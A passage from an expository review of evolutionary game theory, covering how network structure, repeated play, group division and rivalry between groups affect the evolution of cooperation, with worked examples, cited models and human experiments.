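Under birth-death updating, players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator now competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc however large the benefit is.

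*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that under this rule selection never favours cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, whatever the starting arrangement. Local competition cancels the benefit of helping, as it did in Taylor's model.

Pairwise comparison with one random neighbour gives the same result. If players instead compare the strategies of all their neighbours and their own, cooperation can spread, but only if b/c exceeds k + 2. The network therefore helps unconditional cooperators only if players compare several neighbours with one another.

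### Networks with unequal degrees

Benjamin Allen and colleagues published a general formula for death-birth updating in 2017. As Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, explain, it covers any network, including those with links of different strengths, and uses coalescence times. A coalescence time is how far back one must trace two players' strategies, on average, to find a common source. If tₙ is the average time for two players at the ends of a random walk of n steps, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed

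t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

Two players competing for the same place are two steps apart. A player's helpers are one step away, and a competitor's helpers are up to three steps away. Cooperators do well if they resemble their own neighbours much more than they resemble their competitors' neighbours, meaning that t₃ is much larger than t₁.

For N players who each have k neighbours in a symmetrical network such as a ring or a wrap-around grid, the formula becomes (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With four neighbours, the threshold is close to 4 in a population of 625 but 7 in a population of 16. If everyone is linked to at least half the population, no benefit is large enough.

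The average degree can be misleading. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, who have no other links. The average degree is just under 2, but Nowak, Tarnita and Antal report a result that implies cooperation is never favoured there, because one step and three steps both connect the centre to an outer player, so t₃ equals t₁.

### When fixed neighbours reduce cooperation

In 2004, Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, where a player does best to dig only if their partner does not. When two neighbours both dig, either could do better by stopping, so compact clusters of diggers do not persist as clusters of cooperators do in the prisoner's dilemma.

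Whether fixed neighbours protect cooperation depends on the payoffs and on how players copy each other. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) adapts the replicator equation to networks. If clearing the road is worth 1.2 to each person and costs 1 in total, 29% of players dig in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours and pairwise comparison, the adapted equation gives 7%. But if clearing the road is worth 3, 80% dig in a well-mixed population and 100% dig on the network.

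### Tit-for-tat on a network

Ohtsuki and Nowak mainly study neighbours who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compare tit-for-tat with AllD, again assuming that the population is large and that payoffs have small effects on reproduction. The next table gives the results of applying their method to the running example with four neighbours. As in the one-third rule, a strategy has an advantage if it is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant is.

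| Population and copying rule | Lowest δ to resist rare defectors | Lowest δ for a single tit-for-tat player to have an advantage | Lowest δ to beat AllD at any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.33 | 0.60 | None is high enough |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Death-birth | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Comparing all neighbours and oneself | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

At δ = 0.8, tit-for-tat passes every test on the network under all four updating rules. In a well-mixed population it needed a starting share of 12.5%. On the network this minimum disappears when players have up to seven neighbours under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison, and up to 11 under the other two rules.

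Birth-death updating and pairwise comparison make it harder for tit-for-tat to resist defectors but easier for it to spread. Under these rules, a network helps whichever strategy would do better if half the population used each. In the running example, tit-for-tat does better in such a population only if δ is above 0.5.

People with many partners may also make more mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak suppose that tit-for-tat players choose the wrong move more often the more neighbours they have, and a quarter of the time when they have ten. In endless games with death-birth updating, a tit-for-tat mutant then has an advantage if b/c is above 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten, or 23.5 with a hundred.

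These calculations leave out AllC, which can undermine tit-for-tat. Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) allowed a wider range of strategies in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, simulating 10,000 players on a grid with four neighbours each. Each player started with random probabilities of answering cooperation with cooperation and of forgiving a defection. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, almost everyone ended up cooperating, even though players copied each other by pairwise comparison, which does not help unconditional cooperators. Cooperation declined at first, and then clusters of players who reliably returned cooperation spread.

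### Does a longer memory help?

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, extend the theory to whole families of strategies on any network. They ask when more than half of all moves are cooperative in the long run, if new strategies rarely appear and payoffs have only small effects. If τ is the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs in one-off games on a given network, the ratio needed in repeated games is

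(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where L depends on the strategies, the length of the game and the rate of mistakes, but not on the network. In endless games without mistakes, L is 5 for strategies that respond with certainty to the partner's last move, such as tit-for-tat. It is about 2.2 for those that also take account of the player's own last move, such as win-stay lose-shift.

| Population | One-off game | Partner's last move | Both players' last moves |
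|---|---|---|---|
| Large and well-mixed | None is high enough | 5 | 2.2 |
| Network with τ = 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Network with τ = 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

When b/c = 3, players who respond only to a partner's last move need the network with τ = 4 to sustain cooperation, but players who also remember their own last move can sustain it without a network.

Remembering more rounds lowers the requirement further when games are likely to be long, but short games have too little history for a long memory to help. Earlier work found no advantage for extended memory in contests between two players, but Sun and colleagues argue that the important test is how strategies fare in an evolving population.

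Mistakes can remove these gains. In infinitely repeated games, any rate of mistakes, however small, makes L infinite for deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Cooperation is then no easier than in a one-off game. Strategies that respond to both players' last moves keep their advantage as long as mistakes are rare.

### Same partners or shared neighbours?

On a grid, people keep the same partners, and those partners' neighbourhoods overlap. Cohen and colleagues separated these two features. They simulated 256 agents that played four-move games with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After each period, every agent copied the most successful agent it had met if that agent had done better than it had, with frequent errors. Each strategy set the chances of cooperating on the first move, after the partner cooperated and after the partner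 defected, so tit-for-tat was one of the possible strategies. Each row below averages 30 runs of 2,500 periods.

| Partners | Average payoff per move | Time spent at high cooperation after first reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| New random partners each period | 1.09 | 1.5% |
| Same neighbours on a grid | 2.56 | 99.7% |
| Same random partners throughout | 2.58 | 99.5% |
| Same random partners, 10% replaced each period | 2.39 | 84% |
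| Same random partners, 30% replaced each period | 2.10 | 40% |
| Same random partners, 50% replaced each period | 1.26 | 6% |

Agents with fixed random partners cooperated as much as agents on a grid, so overlapping neighbourhoods were unnecessary. Replacing some partners temporarily had little effect at 10%, but at 50% cooperation almost disappeared. (In the last three rows, agents also played unequal numbers of games, which by itself lowers the average payoff only to 2.48.)

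Keeping the same partners protects cooperation because an agent's imitators are also its future partners. If a reciprocator does well, its neighbours copy it, and it then meets more reciprocators. If a defector does well, its neighbours copy it too, so it soon has defectors for partners and its payoff falls. This can happen even though each game is too short for the threat of retaliation to have much effect.

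Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen conclude in *Beyond Geography* that distant links can support cooperation if they last. They apply this to online communities, where people often deal with partners who do not know each other. In their simulations, a player on a grid has 12 others exactly three steps away, while a player in a large random network has about 36, yet both kinds of population reached high cooperation in about 25 periods. The agents copied only the partners they played with, so the simulations do not show whether lasting partners would be enough if people copied strangers.

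### When one relationship affects another

Reciprocity on a network assumes that people keep their relationships separate. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when they do not. If Charlie has just defected against Bob, Bob may defect against Alice, either because he confuses her with Charlie or because he passes on the treatment he received. Players using the contagion strategy pass on defection deliberately, but under crosstalk this happens only some of the time, and players can also pass on cooperation.

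If players use tit-for-tat, a single player who always defects (AllD) eventually stops all cooperation, whatever the network and however rarely players mix up their partners (crosstalk). Forgiveness can limit the damage. Reiter and colleagues placed one defector among 15 players who forgave a third of defections, with b = 3 and c = 1. On a ring, the forgiving players earned more than the defector as long as the crosstalk rate was no more than 85%. When everyone interacted with everyone else, the limit was 41%.

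Crosstalk harms cooperation more in dense networks because a player with many partners has usually just met someone other than the current partner. On a ring, there is a good chance that the last partner and the current one are the same person, in which case crosstalk changes nothing. More neighbours also slow the return to full cooperation after a single mistake.

Too much forgiveness lets defectors exploit everyone. The level of forgiveness that best protects cooperators at first rises with crosstalk, because forgiving players stop defection from spreading. When crosstalk is frequent, they can no longer stop it, so they do better to forgive less and limit what defectors gain. In evolutionary simulations with a benefit of ten times the cost and crosstalk half the time, forgiving strategies became common on a ring and a square grid, but not where everyone interacted with everyone else.

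### What people do on fixed networks

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tested the grid model with 400 students in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges were joined, and in each of 25 rounds chose one move to play against all four. The payoffs matched a donation game in which the benefit was three times the cost. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and ten got new ones every round.

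Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined in both cases. The difference was not statistically significant over the course of the game, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed. People copied successful neighbours more often, but they also changed strategy without any example to follow. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 28% of the time, and such random changes break up clusters.

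Twenty-five rounds may also have been too few. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) presents a simulation in which average payoffs recover only after about 40 rounds, and recommends experiments of at least 60 rounds. However, the payoffs recover only when players also count an interaction with themselves, and the students had no such interaction.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test with high-school students. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network with two to 16 neighbours each. In many models, cooperation does especially well on irregular networks. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. The same students then played 59 rounds with changing neighbours, and cooperation was low from the start.

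The students seemed to respond to what their neighbours did rather than to how much their neighbours earned. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had too. Those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when their neighbours had been cooperative. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that network structure has little effect on human cooperation, because people who behave this way do not copy their most successful neighbour, as the models assume they do.

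Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found that network structure had no significant effect on average contributions. Groups of 24 people each played on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network.

### Were the benefits too small?

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suggested that earlier experiments had failed because b/c was not greater than k. They tested this on rings in which each person had one, two or three neighbours on each side. Participants again chose one move for all their neighbours, then saw everyone's choices and payoffs.

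In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each, and the benefit of cooperation was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds. It combined two, four or six neighbours (k) with benefits of two, four or six times the cost (b/c). In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable where b/c was greater than k and kept falling elsewhere. Where b/c equalled k, cooperation in the last round was no higher than where b/c was less than k. Larger benefits alone could not explain the result, since the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for b/c, and cooperation declined at the same benefits when neighbours changed.

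Cooperators also formed clusters only where b/c was greater than k. In those networks, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other fixed networks. Rand and colleagues therefore suggest that players in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment switched often partly because the payoffs were unfavourable.

For games that do not match a donation game, Rand and colleagues used a generalised version of b/c.

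| Experiment | Network | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours (k) | Is b/c greater than k? | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | Grid | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Suri and Watts | Five types | 2.67 | 5 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Grid | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Irregular | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues | Ring | 4 or 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
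| Rand and colleagues | Ring | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The rule explains most of the earlier failures, including four other experiments that Rand and colleagues list. Traulsen and colleagues' grid was even less favourable than the table shows, because the threshold rises to 7 when there are only 16 players. All the successful combinations in Rand and colleagues' experiments pass this stricter test at the average group size.

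The experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues met the condition but did not produce stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues reply that it used each network only once, so it provides two independent observations, and that school students may experiment more than adults. These are reasonable cautions, but the experiment was large and cooperation fell in the same way on both networks. Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment had the same result, but it is easier to discount because participants did not know the payoffs.

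It is also unclear whether people in the successful networks were copying high earners. Rand and colleagues note that when b/c is greater than k, a cooperator with just one cooperative neighbour still earns more than zero, so the same rule would hold if people cooperated as long as they did not lose by it.

Reciprocity could also produce the threshold. Suppose each person's chance of cooperating equals the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating then costs a person kc and makes each of their k neighbours 1/k more likely to cooperate in the next round, for a total expected return of b. With changing neighbours, most of that return would go to other people. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* offers another alternative by modelling players who learn by reinforcement. Its simulations show more cooperation with two fixed neighbours than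 with changing ones at b/c = 6, but not at b/c = 2.

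## Does dividing a population into groups help?

Dividing a population into groups helps cooperation if cooperators gather in some groups more than in others, and those groups then outgrow the rest or players in other groups copy them. Grouping can also reduce cooperation, because in a small group players can get ahead by making their partners worse off.

### Two groups of ten

Suppose ten cooperators and ten defectors live in two groups of ten and play one-off donation games within their own group, with b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperators could be split nine and one between the groups, or eight and two.

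| | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Group with nine cooperators | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Group with one cooperator | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| **Average over both groups** | **1.40** | **0.60** |
| Group with eight cooperators | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Group with two cooperators | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Average over both groups** | **0.93** | **1.07** |

In the group with nine cooperators, each cooperator has eight cooperators among nine possible partners and earns an average of 3 × 8/9 − 1 = 1.67. The lone defector always meets a cooperator and earns 3. Defectors earn 1.33 more than cooperators in every group in the table. With a nine-and-one split, cooperators still earn more on average overall, because nine of the ten cooperators are in the group where everyone does well. With an eight-and-two split, more cooperators are in the group made up mostly of defectors, and defectors earn more on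 average overall.

Measuring assortment gives the same answer. If one group of ten has nine cooperators and the other has one, a cooperator meets a cooperator 80% of the time and a defector meets one 20% of the time. The difference, r, is 0.6, well above the threshold of one third. If the groups have eight and two cooperators, the chances are 64% and 36%, so r is 0.29, which is below the threshold.

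If the twenty players formed two groups at random, the cooperators would split this unevenly, nine and one or ten and none, only about once in 900 tries. Something else has to bring them together, such as children staying in their parents' group.

The advantage also fades if the groups never change. Suppose each player leaves an average of one child plus one more for each point earned, and all children stay in their parents' group. With the nine-and-one start, cooperators rise from 50% of the population to 60% in the next generation and about 70% in the two after that, although their share falls within both groups. By then nearly everyone lives in the first group, where defectors are gaining, so the cooperators' overall share drops to 65% in the fourth generation. Cooperation lasts only if new differences between groups keep appearing.

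Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Razib Khan's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* uses this idea to introduce a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, in which splitting keeps groups different from one another.

### Groups that grow and split

*Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) describes Traulsen and Nowak's model, in which a population is divided into m groups, each with room for n members. At each step one individual reproduces, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to do so. The offspring joins its parent's group. If the group then has more than n members, it usually loses one at random, but occasionally it splits in two and a random group dies out. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within a group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often.

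If splits are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m.

A single cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group. Selection works against them there, which lowers their chances in proportion to (n − 1)c + b. Their group must then take over the population. Selection favors them at this stage because their group splits more often than groups of defectors, which raises their chances in proportion to (m − 1)(b − c). The gain exceeds the loss when b/c is greater than 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to 1 + n/m when there are many groups.

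Many small groups are therefore best. If 4,000 people live in 200 groups of 20, b/c only has to exceed 1.1. If they live in 40 groups of 100, it has to exceed about 3.5, so cooperation would fail in the running example, where b/c is 3.

Migration makes the condition stricter. If a newborn moves to another group with probability λ, and a full group splits with probability q after a birth, the threshold becomes

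b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q.

The added term is the average number of migrants per split. A defector who joins a group of cooperators has a good chance of taking it over, while a cooperator who joins a group of defectors is at a disadvantage. In the running example with 200 groups of 20, cooperation can withstand up to 1.9 migrants per split. If groups split once in 1,000 births, only about one newborn in 500 can move.

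The model also leaves out local competition. A new group replaces a random group from anywhere in the population, so cooperators do not mainly displace other cooperators the way they did in Taylor's model of patches. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) note in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that earlier models of group selection all let every group compete equally with every other. Where new groups mostly replace similar groups nearby, the threshold of 1 + n/m is probably too low.

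Grouping also helps cooperation only if cooperative groups do better than others. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, studied groups that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other while the members of each group play one among themselves. When groups met at random, cooperative groups lost out just as cooperators do within a group, and cooperation disappeared. Cooperation could survive when groups were arranged in a ring and played only their neighbours, especially if the most successful neighbour filled each vacant place.

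### Reciprocity in small groups

In one-off games, dividing a population into groups cannot hurt cooperators, because they cannot survive in a well-mixed population anyway. In repeated games, cooperation may already do well without groups, so dividing the population can reduce it.

Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, compared ways of dividing a population of 120 players, from 60 pairs to a single group. Everyone plays an endlessly repeated donation game with each member of their own group and makes the wrong move once in 1,000 rounds. Players choose among the 16 deterministic strategies based on both players' last moves. They usually copy members of their own group, occasionally copy someone from another group, and very rarely try a strategy at random. When a player considers copying someone who earns 0.5 more, they do so 99%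 of the time.

Murase and colleagues explain their results with five of the strategies, which together produce about as much cooperation as all 16. The five are AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and S7, which cooperates only after both players have defected. For these five, their formulas give roughly the following cooperation rates when mistakes are very rare.

| Benefit (cost = 1) | 60 groups of two | One group of 120 |
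|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 11% |
| 3 | 38% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

At the lowest benefit, groups help because tit-for-tat can displace AllD more easily. When one player in a pair uses tit-for-tat and the other AllD, both earn about 0, so each is equally likely to copy the other. Once both use tit-for-tat, they earn 0.25 each, since mistakes leave them cooperating about half the time. Pairs of defectors earn nothing, so they tend to copy the tit-for-tat players. A single tit-for-tat player therefore has nearly a one-in-two chance of converting the whole population. In one group of 120, the chance is below one in five, because a few tit-for-tat players must first appear by luck before they benefit from each other. Cooperation doesn't last in either population, because AllC and win-stay lose-shift replace tit-for-tat, and defectors then replace them.

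At a benefit of 3, win-stay lose-shift is secure in one large group but not in pairs. When it meets S7, they repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate, then S7 exploits its partner, then both defect. S7 averages 1.67 per round and win-stay lose-shift 0.33. In a large group of win-stay lose-shift players, a lone S7 player earns less than the others, who average about 2 per round with each other. S7 players would have to make up about a third of the group before they earned more than the rest.

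In a pair, the S7 player is compared only with its victim, who earns 0.33 and almost certainly copies it. Both then earn 1, half as much as before, so they readily copy win-stay lose-shift players from other pairs. But the first to switch back earns less than their partner and almost always returns to S7. With the payoffs above, a switch back converts the whole pair only about once in 600,000 attempts. A player in a cooperative pair copies S7 from a lower-earning pair about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the partner then nearly always follows. S7 therefore spreads, and AllD can replace it. The higher payoffs of cooperative pairs are enough to prevent this only when the benefit is above 5.

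Murase and colleagues describe a conflict between "partners", which aim for full cooperation, and "rivals", which never let the other player earn more than they do. AllD, grim trigger and tit-for-tat are all rivals. Imitation within a pair depends only on who earns more, so reducing the other player's payoff by 1 is as useful as gaining 1. Imitation between pairs favors players who do well together. With only one pair, Murase and colleagues found very little cooperation. Adding pairs increased cooperation up to a limit, but the number of groups hardly mattered when each had 32 members.

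In another version, players explored new strategies more often. When a strategy entered a group from outside, it came from mutation 1 time in 100 and from copying between groups the rest of the time. Among 100 pairs, cooperation was about 50% whatever the benefit. In one group of 200, there was hardly any cooperation when the benefit was low and almost full cooperation when it was intermediate or high.

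In Murase and colleagues' groups, players mostly compete with the same few people they play with. This seems to explain why the effect is negative there, even though assortment increased cooperation in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*. In that paper's model, assortment changes only whom players meet, and they still compete with the whole population.

Groups may also help at low benefits only under certain conditions. Nowak showed that frequent mutation can produce nearly full cooperation in large populations without groups. But when he allowed only strategies like those in Murase and colleagues' model, which almost always respond in the same way to a given outcome of the last round, players in prisoner's dilemmas did not reach the highest payoff even in a population of 1,000. So groups may be most useful where players have few strategies to choose from or rarely try new ones.

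### Being both partner and rival

Players with longer memories can use a "friendly rival" strategy, which cooperates fully with its own kind but never earns less than its partner, whatever the partner does. No strategy that remembers only one round can do both.

Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, simulated 1,000 pairs of players who could remember up to three rounds. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% even when its benefit was low. When players could remember only one round, cooperation stayed at an intermediate level, because players in other pairs kept imitating win-stay lose-shift, which then lost to the defectors in those pairs. A friendly rival can take over a pair of defectors because it does not earn less than the remaining defector.

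In well-mixed populations, friendly rivals did not become common, and cooperation stayed low when the benefit was 1.5. Only about one in 2.6 million three-round strategies is a friendly rival. Without groups, being either a partner or a rival is usually enough.

Frequent mutation also helped the friendly rivals, much as it helps tit-for-tat against AllC. It kept introducing defectors, which removed the more lenient cooperators before they could take over.

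### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists disagree about what to call the process that favours cooperators in divided populations. Some call it group selection, or multilevel selection, and attribute it to cooperative groups doing better than other groups, while others call it kin selection and attribute it to cooperators helping others who carry the same gene. Traulsen and Nowak presented their result as group selection and questioned whether kin selection could explain it.

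The two groups of ten show how both accounts can describe the same change. As before, each player has on average one child plus one for each point earned.

| Change in the cooperators' share of the population | Nine and one | Eight and two |
|---|---|---|
| From differences in growth between groups | +16 points | +9 points |
| From changes within groups | −6 points | −10.7 points |
| **Total** | **+10 points** | **−1.7 points** |

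Hamilton's rule gives the same totals without reference to groups. Cooperators' average advantage is rb − c, which is 0.8 for nine and one. Multiplying this by x(1 − x) = 0.25 and dividing by the average of two children per player gives 0.1, an increase of ten percentage points. For eight and two, the same calculation gives a decrease of 1.7 points.

Lehmann and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's condition from kin selection theory. Splits and migration are so rare in that model that all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time either happens, so relatedness within groups is 1. Lehmann and colleagues also studied a more conventional model in which all adults reproduce at once and then die. Without migration, relatedness in this model is about 1 − (n − 1)/m, or 0.905 with 200 groups of 20. Hamilton's rule then requires b/c to be above 1/0.905, or about 1.1, the same threshold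 as before. They concluded that calling this a mechanism separate from kin selection would only cause confusion.

The dispute became more heated in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson criticised kin selection theory in *Nature*. In reply, 137 researchers signed a letter accusing the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory (Birch and Okasha, 2015). Birch and Okasha, quoted by ProSocial World (2017), write that most researchers in the field seem to regard the two approaches as equivalent. Supporters of multilevel selection can accept this too. ProSocial World (2015) argues that the confusion comes from treating equivalent theories as rivals, one of which must replace the other.

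Others deny that the translation always works. In *A Simple Model of Group Selection*, van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014) present group selection models that they say inclusive fitness, the method behind Hamilton's rule, cannot analyse. In *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models*, Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2012) object that the rule can fail to match models in which group sizes vary, and that it gives only the current direction of change. In the growing groups of ten, for example, cooperators meet the rule's condition at the start, but their share is falling by the fourth generation.

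In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) offers a way to settle part of the argument. He shows that one can write a correct version of the rule for any change in a population, but its terms are meaningful only if they fit how behaviour affects reproduction. The simple rule suits one-off donation games, where each act has the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does.

The simple rule needs an additional term for tit-for-tat. In the running example with δ = 0.8, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to a defector, who gains 3. Two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, which is 8 more than the 2 they would earn if these effects simply added up. Each receives the extra 8 only if both use tit-for-tat. Including it gives r(3 + 8) > 1, or r > 1/11, the threshold already found for rare tit-for-tat players. Without it, the threshold would be 1/3.

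Researchers also disagree about causes, which the mathematics cannot settle. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies and argue that researchers often answer different questions. Some ask how a trait's frequency changes, and others ask whether individuals or groups become adapted. A difference in growth between groups does not prove that group life caused the difference. If healthy people have more children wherever they live, a group that happens to contain more healthy people will grow faster even if its members never interact.

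Both approaches give the same condition for cooperation to spread in Traulsen and Nowak's model, so the choice of name makes no difference there. It matters more when researchers use a formula outside the conditions for which they derived it, or infer from a group's success that its members evolved to serve the group. In Murase and colleagues' model, for instance, cooperation spreads between groups only because individuals copy successful outsiders, and no group ever replaces another.

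## Does rivalry between groups make reciprocity last?

Rivalry between groups can help reciprocity last, as Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues found in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024). In their simulations, cooperation collapsed when people played repeatedly within their groups but the groups did not compete. It also usually failed when groups competed but people met only once. When people played repeatedly and their groups competed, cooperation within groups often lasted.

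Efferson and colleagues try to explain why people cooperate with someone they do not expect to meet again. One explanation is that people evolved a habit of treating strangers as lasting partners. In our ancestors' small groups, a person would lose little by being kind to a partner who never returned, but could lose a lot by cheating one who did. Delton and Krasnow (2014) defend a model of this kind against the criticism that it also needs cultural selection. The competing explanation is that groups with many cooperators defeated groups with few. Both explanations predict that people favour their own group, so the team simulated each mechanism alone and then the two together.

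### A game with graded transfers

Each player in a pair starts with an endowment of 1. The first mover can give any part of it to the second mover, and the amount given doubles. The second mover can then give back any part of her own endowment, and that amount doubles too. If both give everything, each ends with 2, and if neither gives anything, each keeps 1. This is a donation game with a benefit of twice the cost, except that players take turns and can cooperate partially.

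A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for how much to give after each amount the partner might have given. These are examples of the main types:

| Type | Gives after receiving nothing | Gives after receiving half | Gives after receiving everything | What two of them end up giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocator | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | The opening amount |
| Escalator | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | Everything |
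| De-escalator | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| Ambiguous reciprocator | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Half |

Perfect reciprocity is tit-for-tat with amounts. An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than a stingy partner did and less than a generous one did.

Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, in three scenarios:

- **Repeated play.** Members of the same group play 100 games in a row with one partner, and groups do not compete.
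- **Contests.** Each group faces a rival group. Everyone plays one game with a member of their own group and one with a member of the rival group, and can treat the two differently. The groups then sometimes fight, less often if they are similar, and an offshoot of the winner replaces the loser.
- **Both.** Contests take place as before, but partners from the same group play 100 games.

A contest can represent a war, competition for a scarce resource or one culture displacing another. Because nobody knows exactly how ancestral groups lived, Efferson and colleagues also varied migration, the starting population and other conditions. They simulated each of the 936 resulting combinations 50 times.

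### Why repetition alone fails

Escalators often spread at first. But once everyone gives everything, nobody finds out how a partner would respond to a smaller transfer. Lenient and cautious escalators therefore earn almost the same, and the population can drift from one to the other.

This drift matters because lenient escalators are easier to exploit. A player who gives 1 less saves 1 but loses twice the amount the partner cuts back. A player therefore gains by giving less if the partner cuts back by less than half as much. The table applies this to very long games, with the strategies above and a more lenient escalator that gives 0.6 after receiving nothing.

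| Residents | Residents' payoff per game | Rare newcomer | Newcomer's payoff per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious escalators | 2.00 | Ambiguous reciprocator | 1.92 |
| Lenient escalators | 2.00 | Ambiguous reciprocator | 2.07 |
| Ambiguous reciprocators | 1.50 | De-escalator | 1.57 |
| De-escalators | 1.00 | Ambiguous reciprocator | 0.93 |

Ambiguous reciprocators can invade lenient escalators but not cautious ones. De-escalators then replace the ambiguous reciprocators, and cooperation ends. This is another indirect invasion, like the spread of AllC that lets defectors into a tit-for-tat population. Efferson and colleagues found that a tiny drift in the degree of escalation was often enough to start this process, because the equilibrium degree was very close to degrees that ambiguous reciprocators could invade.

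The University of Zurich's research summary, *Combination of Group Competition and Repeated Interactions Promotes Cooperation*, attributes the collapse to an incentive to always cooperate a little less than one's partner. In the example, that incentive exists only when the partner is too lenient.

The result depends on whether ambiguous reciprocity is possible, meaning that one strategy can both escalate and de-escalate. Cooperation lasted under a wide range of conditions when a single number determined a player's whole response, which ruled out such strategies. It never lasted when mutations could change a player's response to a partner who gave nothing separately from the response to one who gave everything.

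A de-escalator would earn 2.14 per game against the lenient escalators, even more than an ambiguous reciprocator would. But if a single number sets the response, small mutations can turn escalation into de-escalation only by passing through perfect reciprocity. Perfect reciprocators match every reduction, so a player gains nothing by giving them less. This barrier probably explains why the simpler strategies kept cooperation going.

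Ambiguous reciprocators themselves soon disappeared, so their rarity among real people would not be evidence against the theory. Efferson and colleagues argue that modellers have no biological reason to exclude ambiguous reciprocators.

Cooperation stayed very low when pairs played 1,000 games instead of 100, and when transfers quadrupled instead of doubling. Cutting migration almost to zero helped only slightly. Mistakes slowed the spread of cooperative strategies so much that repeated play failed even when ambiguous reciprocity was impossible.

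### What contests need on their own

Contests without repeated play produced cooperation within groups only when three conditions held together:

- Only 8 of each group's 24 members migrated per generation, rather than 16, so groups stayed more different from each other.
- The richer group was very likely to win. Cooperation appeared only at the highest of four settings for how strongly a group's resources affected the result.
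- People migrated before they played, so the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it fought.

The timing of migration can make a large difference. Suppose two groups of 24 play before a contest between them. Everyone in one group cooperates and ends with a payoff of 2, for a total of 48, while everyone in the other ends with 1, for a total of 24. If 8 members of each group leave before the contest and newcomers with 1.5 each replace them, the totals become 44 and 28. If 16 leave, the totals become 40 and 32, so the cooperative group's lead shrinks by two thirds, from 24 to 8.

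With repeated play alone, late migration has the opposite effect. It separates former partners before they compete to reproduce, which slightly helps cooperation.

A cooperative group also gains little from winning if its next rival is its own offshoot, because the two are equally cooperative. Efferson and colleagues varied how often this happened by moving all, half or none of the groups to new locations each generation. They conclude that counting ancient wars cannot settle whether group selection shaped human behaviour, because researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

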